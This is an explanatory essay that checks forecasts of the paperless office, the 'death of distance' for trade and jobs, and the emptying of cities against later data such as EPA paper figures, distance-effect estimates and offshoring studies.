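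In January 1970, *Administrative Management*, an American trade magazine for office managers, predicted that electronic communications devices would replace memos, letters and other forms "to a large extent" by the end of the decade, according to Infostory's *The Paperless Office of the Future, Still*, a collection of such quotations. Its discussion was mainly about dictating machines, calculators and microfilm, with little about computers.

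The best-known forecasts come from BusinessWeek's *The Office of the Future* (1975), which collected predictions from equipment makers and consultants. Vincent Giuliano of the consultancy Arthur D. Little predicted that businesses would be using less paper for records and correspondence by 1980. He also predicted that "by 1990, most record-handling will be electronic", which could happen even if paper use did not fall.

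George Pake, who ran Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, described the office he expected to have in 1995. He would use a screen and keyboard on his desk to call up documents from his files and read his mail. He said he didn't know how much printed paper he would want. Later writers have often overstated this as a prediction of the paperless office. American Heritage's *The Myth of the Paperless Office*, for instance, describes Pake as seeing the paperless office on the horizon.

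The same article quoted doubters, who also had products to sell. Evelyn Berezin, whose company Redactron made text-editing typewriters, thought the change would take a long time because changing how people do business always does. She pointed out that the data-processing industry of the 1950s had expected the whole world to move to computers by 1960. Robert Hendel, who ran a small supplier of word-processing systems, dismissed talk of drastic change in the office as "gobbledygook" that IBM spread to make customers feel they needed IBM. Jack Goldman, Xerox's chief scientist, was sure that offices would store their information on something other than paper, but unsure what it would be. He suggested magnetic or optical disks and did not rule out microfilm. Giuliano correctly thought microfilm was a stopgap, because people could not easily handle it or write on it.

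In 1978 F. W. Lancaster, a professor of library science at the University of Illinois, published *Toward Paperless Information Systems*. He focused more on science than on business, and outlined a system for the year 2000 in which researchers would write, submit, review and read papers at terminals.

By then there was good reason to doubt Giuliano's first date. EDP Analyzer (1978), a newsletter for computer managers, reported knowing of fewer than 20 American companies that had formally organized to plan their future office, all of them very large. Other companies would have had only two years to catch up. Giuliano was still recommending the change in *The Mechanization of Office Work* (1982), a Scientific American article which argued that moving from paperwork to electronics could improve productivity, customer service and job satisfaction.

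### How much paper Americans used

The most useful long series comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which estimates how much of each product enters the country's municipal waste, including what people later recycle. In the EPA's *Advancing Sustainable Materials Management* (2020), "office-type papers" means high-grade paper, such as copier and printer paper, from homes as well as workplaces. The table shows the agency's totals in short tons (2,000 pounds) and the amount per US resident.

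| Year | Office-type paper, million tons | Pounds per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1.5 | 17 |
| 1970 | 2.7 | 26 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 35 |
| 1990 | 6.4 | 51 |
| 2000 | 7.4 | 53 |
| 2005 | 6.6 | 45 |
| 2010 | 5.3 | 34 |
| 2015 | 4.5 | 28 |
| 2018 | 4.0 | 24 |

Total US office paper use nearly tripled between 1970 and 2000, then fell by almost half by 2018. The average American used slightly less office paper in 2018 than in 1970, when *Administrative Management* was forecasting that it would be replaced.

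The agency's table lists only selected years, so it doesn't show the exact peak. The economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q, put the peak in 1999 in *The myth of “The Myth of the Paperless Office”* (2007). Waste360, a trade publication, gives 7.67 million tons and 56.25 pounds per person for an unnamed year. Those figures imply a population of 273 million, which also fits 1999. A 2008 article in *The Economist*, which Infostory quotes, said that American office workers had been using less paper since 2001. A peak between 1999 and 2001 fits all of these sources.

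Although these are waste statistics, they follow purchases closely. The agency estimates them from production figures, adjusted for imports and exports, rather than by weighing what offices throw out. It treats office paper as discarded at about the time it is made, so clearing out old files does not add to the total. The tonnage in any given year is less certain than the trend. Waste360 cites an industry figure of 9.31 million tons for 2000, about a quarter more than the agency's.

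The evidence for the years since 2018 comes from paper mills and covers a wider category, "printing-writing paper", which includes the paper for books, magazines and advertising mail. PaperAge's *Total U.S. Printing-Writing Paper Shipments Decreased 11% in December 2025* (2026) reports that American mills shipped 8 per cent less of it in 2025 than in 2024. The part closest to office use is uncoated free sheet, which includes ordinary copier paper. Its shipments fell by 9 per cent in the first nine months of 2025, according to Lesprom's *U.S. printing-writing paper shipments down 9% in September*.

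The decline has continued into 2026. Lesprom's *U.S. printing-writing paper shipments drop 7% in March 2026* reports that shipments were 7 per cent lower that month than in March 2025, and that purchases of uncoated free sheet, a figure that takes account of foreign trade, were 5 per cent lower in February than a year before.

None of these sources gives a tonnage for office paper in 2025. If use kept falling after 2018 at its average rate since 2000, about 3.4 per cent a year, Americans used about 3.1 million tons in 2025, or 18 pounds each. Shipments have lately been falling faster, so the true figure may be lower. If use grew steadily between 1970 and 1980, it was about 3.3 million tons in 1975. On these estimates, total US office paper use has only recently fallen back to its level when Giuliano made his forecast.

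Figures for all paper are a poor guide to office use, though writers on this subject often quote them. AF&PA, the trade association for American paper mills, reports that the United States produced 66.3 million tons of paper and board in 2025. More than half of the mills' capacity is for the material used in cardboard boxes. Conversable Economist's *The Paperless Office* (2012) quotes a 24 per cent fall in total North American paper consumption between 2006 and 2009, but that includes newsprint and packaging, which both shrink in a recession regardless of how much paper offices use.

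### The scores

*Administrative Management* gave no number, but if "to a large extent" meant half, it predicted about 1.3 million tons by 1980. The actual figure was 4 million tons, and a forecast of no change would have been about twice as close.

| Forecast | Direction | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Administrative Management* (1970): electronics largely replace office paper by 1980 | Wrong: use rose by half | About twice the baseline's error | Decades too early |
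| Giuliano (1975): paper for records and correspondence falling by 1980 | Wrong in 1980, right from about 2000 | None given | About 20 years too early |
| Giuliano (1975): most record-handling electronic by 1990 | Right | No good measure | Too early for documents, probably |
| Pake (1975): files and mail on a desk terminal in 1995 | Right | Right for well-equipped offices | Right |
| Berezin (1975): the change will take a long time | Right | None given | None given |
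| Lancaster (1978): scientific papers handled electronically by 2000 | Right | Partly right | Some years too early |

Giuliano's first forecast is slightly harder to score than the table suggests, because he referred only to records and correspondence, while the agency's figures also cover reports, drafts and children's homework. Letters and files could have shrunk while the rest grew, but there is no evidence from the time that they did. Calvert (1987) wrote in *The paperless office* that offices were using more paper than ever. He was vice-president of a trade association for makers of business equipment, whose members would have gained by saying the opposite.

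Whether his second forecast came true depends on what counts as a record. Large companies had kept payrolls and customers' bills on computers since the 1960s, so by number of entries the forecast may have come true before 1990. But letters, contracts and personnel files mostly stayed in cabinets. According to an *IBM Systems Journal* article quoted by Infostory, digital storage became cheaper than paper in 1996, so an office that moved its documents onto disks in 1990 was probably paying more to store them.

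*Paper as an Analytic Resource for the Design of New Technologies* (Sellen and Harper, 1997) examined work at the International Monetary Fund in Washington, partly through fieldwork in May 1995, the year Pake had named in his forecast. All 3,000 staff were on a computer network, and the economists had laptops with docking stations. The economists also had their own printers, which they used heavily. Pake had predicted the equipment correctly, and he was sensible not to guess how much paper people would use.

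Lancaster's system arrived in stages. In 2007 John Q wrote that academic journals had nearly given up paper submissions, but a journal had just asked one of his readers for three printed copies as well as an e-mailed file.

Hendel was right in the short run but not in the long run. Most firms in 1975 were buying stand-alone machines that didn't disrupt the office. Since then, most managers have come to type their own letters, and the practice of giving each boss a secretary, which the article treated as the chief obstacle to the new machines, has largely disappeared.

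### How records can go electronic while paper use grows

The forecasters tended to treat paper and electronic records as shares of a fixed total, so that more of one had to mean less of the other. The number of sheets an office uses depends on several things:

sheets = documents × share printed × copies of each × pages per copy ÷ pages per sheet

Suppose an office in 1975 produces 1,000 documents a month and prints one copy of each. By 1995 it produces 4,000 a month, prints one copy of 30 per cent of them, and keeps the other 70 per cent only on the computer. Giuliano's forecast about records has come true for this office, but it now prints 1,200 documents a month, which takes a fifth more paper if they are the same length as before.

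Computers greatly increased the first factor and at first did little to reduce the second. The automation that firms were buying in 1975 was essentially a better typewriter. IBM's magnetic-tape machine, for instance, recorded what a secretary typed, let her correct it, and retyped the page by itself. A second or third draft, which had taken her an afternoon, now took a few minutes and more paper.

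Laser printers and photocopiers then did the same for everybody else. One of John Q's readers remembered that offices printed far more when fast, quiet laser printers replaced slow, noisy printers. Xerox's Palo Alto centre, where Pake was planning his office of 1995, had developed the laser printer.

The order in which the equipment arrived also mattered. In 1981 Xerox began selling a networked workstation that put much of Pake's vision into practice, but each one cost more than $16,000 and few companies bought them. Companies bought personal computers instead, most of which were not connected to a network until the 1990s. Until then, printing a report was usually the only easy way to show it to a colleague. A history quoted by Infostory describes the result as a hybrid, in which people prepared documents on computers but usually shared them on paper.

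Networks removed that obstacle, but for a while they too increased printing, because they gave people more to read. At the Monetary Fund, research assistants picked out stories from online news services and printed them for the economists.

### What people did with the paper

Habit explains some of this printing, but Abigail Sellen and Richard Harper thought paper was often the better tool, and they studied how people used it. They worked for a Xerox laboratory in Cambridge and acknowledged that their employer benefited from the continuing use of paper.

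The researchers began their study of the International Monetary Fund with six months of observation and 138 interviews. They then asked 25 of the interviewees to log everything they did for five days, and interviewed each one every evening about which documents they had handled and whether these were on paper or on screen. The most detailed figures come from only eight economists, because the others were away too often to complete their logs.

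The eight spent 71 per cent of their writing time editing and reviewing and 29 per cent drafting. They mostly revised their own sections on screen, but 89 per cent of the time they had paper beside them, usually other parts of the same report or last year's version. A 1995 screen was too small to show these together. They always reviewed colleagues' text by marking it up on paper. Handwriting kept the comments visibly separate from the text and left the author to decide which changes to make.

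Nearly half of the editing and reviewing took place face to face. In those meetings, participants worked from paper alone 82 per cent of the time and from both paper and a computer the rest of the time. People round a table could see which page a colleague had reached, or that she had put the report aside. Economists also liked to carry important reports by hand to the department that reviewed them, because they could explain difficult points on the spot and be sure the document had arrived.

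The International Monetary Fund is an extreme case. Its reports combine the judgements of several economists and have to be consistent with one another, which takes more negotiation than most office writing. Sellen and Harper expected paper to play a smaller part where the work was easier. They chose to study the Fund because of its documents, so the percentages do not describe the average office.

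*The Myth of the Paperless Office*, a 2002 book by Sellen and Harper, drew on studies that they and their colleagues had made of hospitals, factories, communications companies, police forces and air-traffic control. Air-traffic controllers tracked each plane with a paper strip about an inch high and eight inches long. A controller could tilt a strip to draw attention to it, reorder the strips as planes changed position, or write on one while talking to a pilot, and an assistant could see at a glance how busy the sector was. No screen at the time could do all of this. According to American Heritage's review of the book, where computers had taken over, the authorities had first simplified the controllers' job by keeping planes to fixed routes.

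A police force gave its officers laptops so that they could enter crime reports while interviewing victims. Officers found themselves focusing on the laptop instead of the victim, and most went back to taking notes on paper and typing them up later. Grossman writes in *Our ongoing love affair with paper* that this doubled their work, but they preferred it. Head office could search the electronic records, but the paper remained because the system's designers had misunderstood the interview.

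These studies are better at explaining why people kept paper than at showing how much of it they used. They closely describe particular tasks over short periods, and the published details don't show how much of the national increase came from marking up drafts and how much from cheap printing.

### The 40 per cent claim

The most often repeated claim from this work is that e-mail increased paper use by 40 per cent. The book's description says that using e-mail in an organization causes "an average 40 percent increase in paper consumption". Neowin's news item *E-mail increases paper usage* attributes the figure to a British study by Harper, who by then directed a research centre at the University of Surrey. A review also titled *The Myth of the Paperless Office* does not mention organizations or an average, and says that e-mail alone had raised office paper use by 40 per cent.

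The figure cannot come from the fieldwork at the Monetary Fund, which did not compare paper use before and after e-mail. Sellen and Harper also said in their 1997 paper that they could find no data on how far office work relied on paper compared with electronic documents. The figure must therefore come from later work or from particular organizations' records. The accounts that repeat it omit how many organizations there were, how long anyone followed them, and what else changed at the same time. Firms that introduced e-mail in the 1990s often bought new computers and laser printers too.

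National figures offer a partial check on the claimed 40 per cent increase. Suppose a tenth of offices had e-mail in 1990 and all of them had it by 2000. An average increase of 40 per cent would then have raised total paper use by about 35 per cent over the decade, if nothing else had changed. The Environmental Protection Agency's total rose by only 16 per cent, even though it includes the paper used in new home printers. Conversable Economist cites a rise of 14.7 per cent for common office paper between 1995 and 2000. The figures that John Q used grew faster, by 5.7 per cent a year from 1985 to 1999, and are consistent with an effect of that size. The claim may well be true of the organizations it was based on, but it looks too high for offices in general.

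Miller's later *Profiles in Garbage* instead links the spread of e-mail and electronic files to a fall in discarded office paper. It reports that Americans discarded 28 per cent less after nine years of decline. Both accounts can be right, because e-mail increased paper use while people printed their messages and reduced it once they stopped.

### Why use fell

Office paper declined slowly at first. John Q calculated that it had fallen by only 0.9 per cent a year since 1999, which still left it about 40 per cent below where the earlier growth would have taken it. He guessed that the decline was speeding up. The agency's figures support this, showing a fall of 2.3 per cent a year between 2000 and 2005 and 4.5 per cent a year over the next five years.

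His own habits suggest what was happening. By 2007 he had almost stopped using paper. He still had cabinets of well-indexed photocopied articles, but he found it quicker to download an article than to check whether he had it. He pointed out that this had become practical only about a decade after e-mail did, once connections were fast enough for attachments. He still used paper mainly to write comments on colleagues' drafts, which the economists in Washington had also always done on paper.

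Sellen and Harper listed what would have to improve before people used less paper: larger or multiple screens, quicker ways to move around a document, portable displays, and software that kept a reviewer's comments apart from the text. All of these later became common in offices. Their explanation of why people used paper was therefore also a conditional forecast of when they would stop. They expected reading long documents to be among the last uses to move to screens, and sales of printed books fit that expectation. Fastmarkets' *Is printing paper a dying business?* says they rose from about 700 million copies in 2019 to about 830 million in 2021.

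Companies also set out to print less. One of John Q's readers, who had worked on this in large corporations, said his employer had about a third as many printers as in 2000. Managers had banned printers from individual offices because they were expensive to maintain. New business software had also ended the overnight mainframe print runs that produced thick reports so that somebody could look up a few numbers.

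The financial crisis of 2008 led more companies to use less paper. A report by the Environmental Paper Network, quoted by Conversable Economist, said that firms short of money had reviewed their paper use and adopted more efficient systems, which it expected them to keep. The agency's figures are consistent with this, as office paper fell by a further 14 per cent between 2010 and 2015 even though the economy was recovering. Similarly, many firms kept home working after the pandemic because they had already paid for the change.

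*The Economist* attributed the fall mostly to a new generation of workers who had grown up with e-mail and felt less need to print. Generational change probably helped, but it cannot explain a quick fall by itself, since only a small part of the workforce retires each year. John Q was not a newcomer in 2007, as he had written his first program with a hand punch.

Two-sided printing may be just as important a cause. Several of John Q's readers said that they printed as much as ever, but now on both sides of the sheet. In the formula above, this doubles the pages per sheet, so a complete switch from one-sided printing would halve paper use without moving any document to a screen. The actual fall per person between 2000 and 2018 was about 54 per cent. Nobody thinks the switch was complete, and some people were already printing on both sides in 2000, so two-sided printing cannot explain the whole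 fall, but it does mean that the fall in tonnage exaggerates how much reading moved to the screen.

People could not stop using paper for contracts, court papers and official files until the rules changed. Congress gave electronic signatures the same general legal standing as ink in 2000, and in mid-2024 the National Archives stopped accepting new paper records from federal agencies, with some exceptions. Lawyers were slow to trust these changes. In the discussion on John Q's blog, one reader wrote that there would never be a paperless law firm because lawyers print every e-mail for the file. Another, a litigator in New York, replied that he had never seen anyone do this and that paper was a shrinking part of what he collected from clients.

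The pandemic kept millions of people away from the office printer for months and forced their employers to accept scanned forms and electronic signatures. It must have reduced printing, but the agency's series ends two years too early to show by how much. Paper use had already fallen by almost half, so the pandemic did not start the decline. Nor is it needed to explain the latest falls. In 2025 mills shipped 8 per cent less printing-writing paper, although the share of days worked at home was roughly steady. Some mills are no longer waiting for demand to recover. AF&PA records that one machine that used to make printing-writing paper restarted in 2025 to make boxboard.

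### How the "myth" has aged

When Sellen and Harper published *The Myth of the Paperless Office* in 2002, the title fairly described the offices around them. American paper use had peaked a year or more earlier, but nobody could yet be sure of that. The book was more careful than its title. It argued that technology would usually change what people used paper for without replacing it, and that an organization could use much less paper if it redesigned the work first. John Q, who admired the book, complained that readers remembered only the title, and that nobody could talk seriously about the paperless office afterward.

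Many who repeated the title treated it as a forecast, and as a forecast it has done badly. American Heritage's reviewer thought a world without paper looked "both unlikely and pointless", and compared it with expecting the typewriter to make the pencil obsolete. The market research firm IDC expected the number of pages printed in the United States to "remain steady" and to reach 1.2 trillion by 2015, which is the same as the no-change baseline. Office paper fell by 14 per cent in the five years to 2015, although two-sided printing means the number of pages probably fell by less.

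Taken literally, the paperless office is still a myth. Few offices have no paper at all, and the country's 18 pounds per person is equal to roughly 1,800 sheets of copier paper a year. However, many offices now meet the looser definition used here, which is that records and correspondence are electronic, with little or no paper. Their staff may print a contract to read on the train, but they file the electronic copy and throw the printout away. Sellen and Harper also foresaw this. They expected a full wastebasket to become a sign that people were working well, because people would use paper while thinking about a document and not for keeping it.

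## Predictions that distance would stop mattering for trade and jobs

Once an office kept its files on a network, its staff no longer had to sit near the filing cabinet. In the 1990s some writers went much further and argued that cheap communication would let companies operate far from their workers, suppliers or customers.

Frances Cairncross, a journalist at *The Economist*, made this argument in a 1995 survey of telecommunications and developed it in her 1997 book *The Death of Distance*. The survey's opening words, as reproduced in the Cypherpunks mailing list's *HUL_loo* (1995), are "The death of distance as a determinant of the cost of communications", which is narrower than the slogan it became. Cairncross thought this change would probably be the most important economic force on society in the first half of the 21st century, affecting where people live and work and how countries trade.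 The fall in cost is easy to check, but the effects on work and trade are separate predictions, and her timetable for them doesn't end for another 24 years.

### What Cairncross got right and wrong

Brookhouse (2000) reports in *Managing design after the 'death of distance'* that the 1998 edition contained 30 predictions. Many are too vague to score, but several are specific enough.

Cairncross's prediction about prices was right. In *Byte ride to everywhere*, she reported that a three-minute call from London to New York cost £3.30 in 1986 and just under 63p in 1997. She put the cost of carrying the call at less than one American cent a minute, so callers were still paying more than thirty times that. In *Telecommunications Survey*, she explained that national monopolies overcharged for international calls to subsidize local ones, and she expected competition to push prices towards costs.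 The American trade negotiator Charlene Barshefsky forecast that international charges would fall by 80 per cent on average. McRae (1997), in *When the global market is just a free telephone call away*, thought they might fall further, and they did. For anybody who already pays for an internet connection, a video call to another continent now costs no more than one to the next street.

Cairncross also made two fairly short-term forecasts about the telephone business, an industry she reported on. In 1997 she thought that in ten years' time wireless would probably carry most voice conversations, and the old monopolies would almost certainly still be powerful. By 2007 the world had more than twice as many mobile subscriptions as fixed lines, and BT and Deutsche Telekom were still giants.

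Her forecast for office services got the direction right. She wrote that any work done with a keyboard and a screen could now move anywhere in the world, limited mainly by time zones. Her examples were the largest employer in Barbados, which processed claim forms for American insurers, and companies in Bangalore that repaired Californian firms' software overnight. Laser Focus World's *The death of distance* (2001) lists a related prediction from the 2001 edition, that developing countries would increasingly run help desks and enter data for rich ones. India and the Philippines have since built large industries on this work. The same list includes a prediction that people would work more at home and use the office for lunch, gossip and brainstorming, which fairly describes many hybrid work schedules.

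Cairncross's predictions about company size held up worst. She expected small companies to compete with large ones around the world, because finding customers and distributing information would cost so little. Layard (1999) replied in a review, *The big picture*, that the same technology made large companies easier to control. He also thought that customers choose famous names for services such as accounting because they struggle to judge the quality. Cairncross had predicted both "more minnows, and more giants", but Layard would have stressed the giants. He counted five big names left in world accountancy, and there are now four. Amazon, one of Cairncross's examples of low entry costs, then ran from a modest office in Seattle and now employs more than a million people.

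Her boldest claim in *Death of distance*, as Mills (1998) summarizes it, was that location would no longer be important to most business decisions. She did not quantify this, but economists have long measured how strongly location affects one kind of business decision, the choice of trading partners.

### The flat world and its critic

Thomas Friedman, a *New York Times* columnist, brought a similar argument to a much larger audience in *The World Is Flat* (2005). In Drum's summary, Friedman argued that Indians in Bangalore could write software as well as Americans in Baltimore, small companies could do what big ones did, and freelancers could compete with IBM.

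Friedman wrote as if this had already happened. Smart People I Know's *The World is NOT flat* (2007) quotes the journalist James Fallows, who recalled asking Friedman why he called the world flat when he knew all the reasons it wasn't. Friedman answered that columnists "don't sell things 51-49". He could have written "flattening", which was more accurate but had less punch. The two words need different tests because "flat" makes a claim about the size of the change as well as its direction.

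The economist Edward Leamer disagreed with the substance of the prediction as well as its wording. In *A Flat World, a Level Playing Field, a Small World After All*, Leamer (2007) argued that a job faces worldwide competition when it does not depend on a relationship between a particular buyer and seller. Most American jobs of that kind, making clothes, shoes and consumer electronics, had left the country decades earlier. Computers standardize more tasks, which can then move, but education and innovation keep creating work that depends on relationships. He gave his own review as an example of such work, because he supposed the journal had a reason for asking him in particular to write it.

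### How trade falls with distance

Leamer also relied on the gravity equation, which economists use to explain how much any two countries trade. It resembles Newton's law of gravity, with the size of each economy in place of mass:

xᵢⱼ = Aᵢ × Bⱼ × Dᵢⱼ^(−θ) × Lᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the value of exports from country i to country j. Aᵢ and Bⱼ represent characteristics of the exporter and the importer, mainly the size of their economies, and Dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. Lᵢⱼ covers links such as a shared border or language. The exponent θ, called the distance effect, measures how steeply trade falls as distance grows. If θ is 0.9, a country 1 per cent further away gets about 0.9 per cent less trade, other things being equal.

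| Distance effect (θ) | Trade left if distance doubles | Trade left if distance is ten times as great |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.45 | 73% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 54% | 13% |

An example from Leamer's draft, copied in dkshare's *Highlights of Leamer review of the world is flat(sic)* (2006), uses a θ of 0.9. Tijuana is about 150 miles from Los Angeles. If it were 10,000 miles away, on the other side of the Pacific, trade between the two cities would be 44 times smaller. (The same passage puts the loss from each doubling of distance at 90 per cent, which is a slip. The correct figure is 46 per cent.)

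If distance were coming to matter less for trade, estimates of θ from recent trade would be closer to zero than estimates from older trade. Growth in world trade alone does not show this. If every cost of trading halved, a French firm might sell twice as much to both Belgium and Chile, and θ would stay the same.

*The Puzzling Persistence of the Distance Effect on Bilateral Trade* (Disdier and Head 2006; journal version 2008) collected 1,467 estimates of how much trade falls with distance, taken from 103 papers with trade data from 1870 to 2001. On average, a 1% increase in distance was associated with about 0.9% less trade, and 90% of the estimates lay between 0.28% and 1.55%. Only one estimate showed trade increasing with distance.

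| Period of the trade data | Average distance effect |
|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 0.63 |
| 1970s | 0.90 |
| 1980s | 0.96 |
| 1990 onwards | 0.95 |

Distance therefore appeared to matter more in the 1990s, when Cairncross was writing, than it had before 1970. Allowing for differences in the countries the papers covered and the statistical methods they used barely changed the result, and the estimates for 1990 onwards were still 0.23 higher than those for the years before 1970. Disdier and Head also found little sign that journals had favoured papers with large distance effects, probably because most economists include distance only to allow for it while studying something else.

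The rise in distance's effect on trade is less certain than its high level. Many pairs of countries traded nothing in 1950, and researchers usually left such pairs out. The economists Felbermayr and Kohler argued that this made estimates for the early years too low. When they used a method that included those pairs, the estimated effect fell over time instead of rising. Carrère and Schiff found some support for a rise using a simpler measure, the average distance of each country's trade, which fell between 1962 and 2000.

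The data in Disdier and Head's collection stop just as broadband was reaching homes. Dhanani's undergraduate thesis, *The Persistence of the Distance Effect in Trade* (2026), added 94 newer papers, bringing the total to 2,700 estimates. He found no decline in θ, and recent estimates cluster between 0.6 and 1.0. A student's thesis is modest evidence, and recent papers may still use old trade figures, but a large fall in θ should have been visible in a collection of that size. The forecast that distance would matter less has so far failed for trade in goods.

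### Why distance still matters

Freight charges are too small to explain how much distance reduces trade. Disdier and Head cite a calculation by the economist Gene Grossman that the measured effect is about ten times larger than shipping costs would produce. They also cite figures showing that four-fifths of American shipments, by value, are in industries that spend less than 4 per cent of the value of their goods on transport. Grossman suspected that the cause was people knowing less about distant countries and having less in common with them.

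Blum and Goldfarb found a distance effect of 1.1 for digital goods consumed over the internet, slightly higher than the average for physical goods. Shipping costs cannot explain this effect, because digital goods are not shipped. One study of the early web cannot settle the question for all digital services, but it casts doubt on the idea that distance matters only because moving things costs money.

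Disdier and Head suggest three further explanations. E-mail and video meetings may do little to reduce the extra cost of sending goods further. Fast delivery may have become more valuable, since a factory that keeps few spare parts in stock depends on it. Trade may also have shifted towards goods that are expensive to sell at a distance. Berthelon and Freund tested a version of this last idea and found that shifts between industries had almost no effect. Duranton and Storper proposed that the change happens within industries instead. In their account, when transport gets cheaper, firms start trading more complicated goods, which take more negotiation and support, so the total cost of distance stays high.

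The distance effect, θ, can also stay high when distance adds less to costs. In the usual theory, θ is how fast trading costs rise with distance multiplied by how strongly trade reacts to costs. If costs rise by 0.3 per cent for each 1 per cent of extra distance, and trade falls by 3 per cent for each 1 per cent of extra cost, θ is 0.3 × 3, or 0.9. If better communication then reduces the first number to 0.225, but buyers become more willing to switch suppliers and the second rises to 4, θ is still 0.9.

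### The jobs that could move abroad

Offshoring, the movement of work to another country, is a test of whether cheap communication made location less important for office jobs. It was a common fear in the United States in 2007, and the Princeton economist Alan Blinder produced the best-known estimates.

Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, ranked more than 800 occupations by how easily a firm could move the work abroad, whether by shipping a product or by sending the result electronically. He based the ranking on detailed descriptions of each job and acknowledged that his judgements were subjective. The Chicago Fed's *How many U.S. jobs might be offshorable?*, a set of Blinder's slides, shows that his most conservative cutoff, an index score of 51 out of 100, classed 22.2 per cent of jobs as offshorable. He estimated that between 22 and 29 per cent of jobs, or roughly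 30 to 40 million, were or would be "potentially offshorable within a decade or two".

Other studies got similar totals. Smith, in *A replication study of Alan Blinder's "How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?"*, reports that Harvard business students put the share of offshorable jobs at 21 to 42 per cent, and that their ratings of occupations had a correlation of 0.60 with Blinder's. Blinder and Krueger (2009), in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, surveyed households and found that about 25 per cent of jobs were offshorable on every measure, whether the workers or professional coders judged the job. Their three preferred measures agreed with one another 70 to 80 per cent of the time, but two people who each labelled a quarter of jobs offshorable at random would agree about 63 per cent of the time.

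These figures are all estimates of technical potential, like the early counts of jobs that people could do from home. Blinder wrote in his abstract that he did not estimate how many jobs would actually move. But he said in his slides that he believed offshoring would eventually become very large, so readers had some reason to take the numbers as a warning.

Offshoring was small at the time. Leamer's draft compares American and Indian records of trade in business, professional and technical services for 2003. The United States reported buying $420 million of these services from unaffiliated Indian firms. India reported selling $8.7 billion to the United States, a total that included sales within the same company. At $100,000 of revenue per job, Leamer calculated that this trade represented between 4,200 and 87,000 jobs, while the American economy was adding almost 200,000 a month. Indian firms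 charged less than American ones, so each dollar probably replaced more American work than he assumed. Even if they charged only a third as much, the upper figure would be about 260,000 jobs, less than two months of growth.

In 2019 Adam Ozimek, then chief economist at the freelancing platform Upwork, checked what had happened to the occupations on Blinder's list. Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019) quotes a *New York Times* account of his results. Of the 26 occupations with available data that Blinder had called "highly offshorable", 15 had grown over the decade and 11 had shrunk. Together they had lost fewer than 200,000 jobs. Occupations in Blinder's next category, "offshorable", had gained more than 1.5 million. If the 22 per cent is read as a forecast of job losses, it implied a loss of nearly 30 million jobs, which was much further from the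 outcome than a forecast of no change would have been.

Job counts cannot show exactly how much work moved abroad. The number of data-entry workers fell, but software may have replaced many of them. The number of actuaries rose, but it might have grown faster if no firm had hired abroad. Ozimek's comparison across occupations, reissued in Economic Innovation Group's *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2023), is better evidence. He found no relationship between Blinder's highest risk ratings and greater job loss.

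They did become more closely related to remote work within the United States. Ozimek concluded that Blinder was right that technology would let people do more jobs from a distance, but wrong to focus on other countries. That conclusion suited his employer, Upwork, which makes its money from remote work, but it fits the jump in home working in 2020. His data end before that jump, so they can't show whether managers who learned to supervise staff remotely have since begun hiring abroad. The second decade of Blinder's forecast also doesn't end until 2027.

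### Cheap calls and costly distance

A company choosing a supplier or an employee has to find one, judge whether to trust them, explain what it wants, and fix any problems. Cheap calls make all of this easier, but for nearby partners as well as distant ones. They also don't remove the differences in law, language, working hours and taste that tend to grow with distance. A British firm could therefore still prefer a supplier in France to one in New York, even if calls between London and New York became almost free.

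Cheaper communication can even increase the value of being close together. Layard argued that the telephone made the skyscraper possible, and with it the crowded city centre, although people might have expected it to scatter workplaces. The telephone replaced the messenger boys who had carried notes between offices, and who would have needed so many lifts that a skyscraper would not have been profitable.

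## Predictions that cities would empty

Many writers expected later improvements in communication to empty city centres, although telephones had helped to fill them. Some predicted decline, with great cities losing their people and jobs. Others predicted sprawl, with cities still growing but spreading out as families and employers moved from the centre to the edge. These forecasts need different tests, because a region that loses 50,000 downtown jobs and gains 80,000 in its suburbs has sprawled without declining.

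People hoped to escape crowded cities before computers existed. Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came* describes how Henry Ford and the critic Lewis Mumford both expected a new industrial revolution to do away with crowded cities.

### Webber's switchboard

The most influential argument came from Melvin Webber, a planner at the University of California, Berkeley, in two essays of 1963 and 1964. *Melvin Webber and the “Nonplace Urban Realm”* (Teitz, 2006) describes his view of the city as a giant switchboard. Webber argued that people gather in cities to reach other people, which used to require living near them, but that cars, aircraft and telephones were making it easier to keep in contact over long distances. A biochemist could take part in projects around the world from his laboratory, and his colleagues abroad might matter more to him than his neighbours.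 Webber concluded that people would live at low densities and belong to several scattered communities at once.

He applied the same reasoning to employers. Hall (2006), in *Melvin M. Webber*, summarizes the argument: the new service industries took in and sent out information, so they could locate wherever they liked. Hall, a British planner and a friend of Webber's, thought Webber was largely extending to the rest of the world what he saw from Berkeley in the early 1960s. California was building freeways everywhere, and its residents would talk on the telephone for hours without caring whether the other person was one mile away or 3,000.

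Webber forecast sprawl. According to Teitz, he never wrote that central cities would wither away, although his essays clearly implied it. In a later editorial for Access, *Spread-City Everywhere*, Webber said that spread-out cities were becoming the standard form worldwide and called the trend "unambiguous everywhere". He also thought that firms were now getting the benefits of agglomeration, or clustering together, without being near one another. He cited Silicon Valley as one example of creative work outside the old centres. Silicon Valley is suburban, but technology firms have paid some of the highest rents in America to be near one another there, which is hard to explain if they could get the same benefits from a distance.

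Webber also helped plan a city of the kind he described. He advised on the master plan for Milton Keynes, a new English town designed around the car when only about half of British households had one. Hall says many planners loved to hate it, while its residents praised the quality of life. The borough had about 287,000 people by 2021. Milton Keynes shows that a low-density city can work, though a government chose the site and built the roads.

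### Leftover baggage

In a 1994 *National Review* article recorded by Elon University, George Gilder predicted that "great cities will hollow out" as their most talented people moved to "rural redoubts" and dealt with the world from there. The following February, in a *Forbes ASAP* debate with the management writer Tom Peters, he said that "cities are leftover baggage from the industrial era" and that "we are headed for the death of cities". Moss (1998) quotes both remarks in *Technology and Cities* and says Gilder based his view on the growth of personal computing and of organizations spread over many places. Gilder gave no date or number, but he said who would leave and where they would go, which is enough to check the direction of his prediction.

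He also made a milder prediction with Esther Dyson, George Keyworth and Alvin Toffler. They wrote that computers and networks would "allow people to live further away from crowded or dangerous urban areas", which could mean moving only as far as a suburb. In a 1995 reply, also recorded by Elon University, the computer scientist David Gelernter said the whole argument was mostly useless when applied to cities, because people love them and would leave only if "sheer rot" drove them out.

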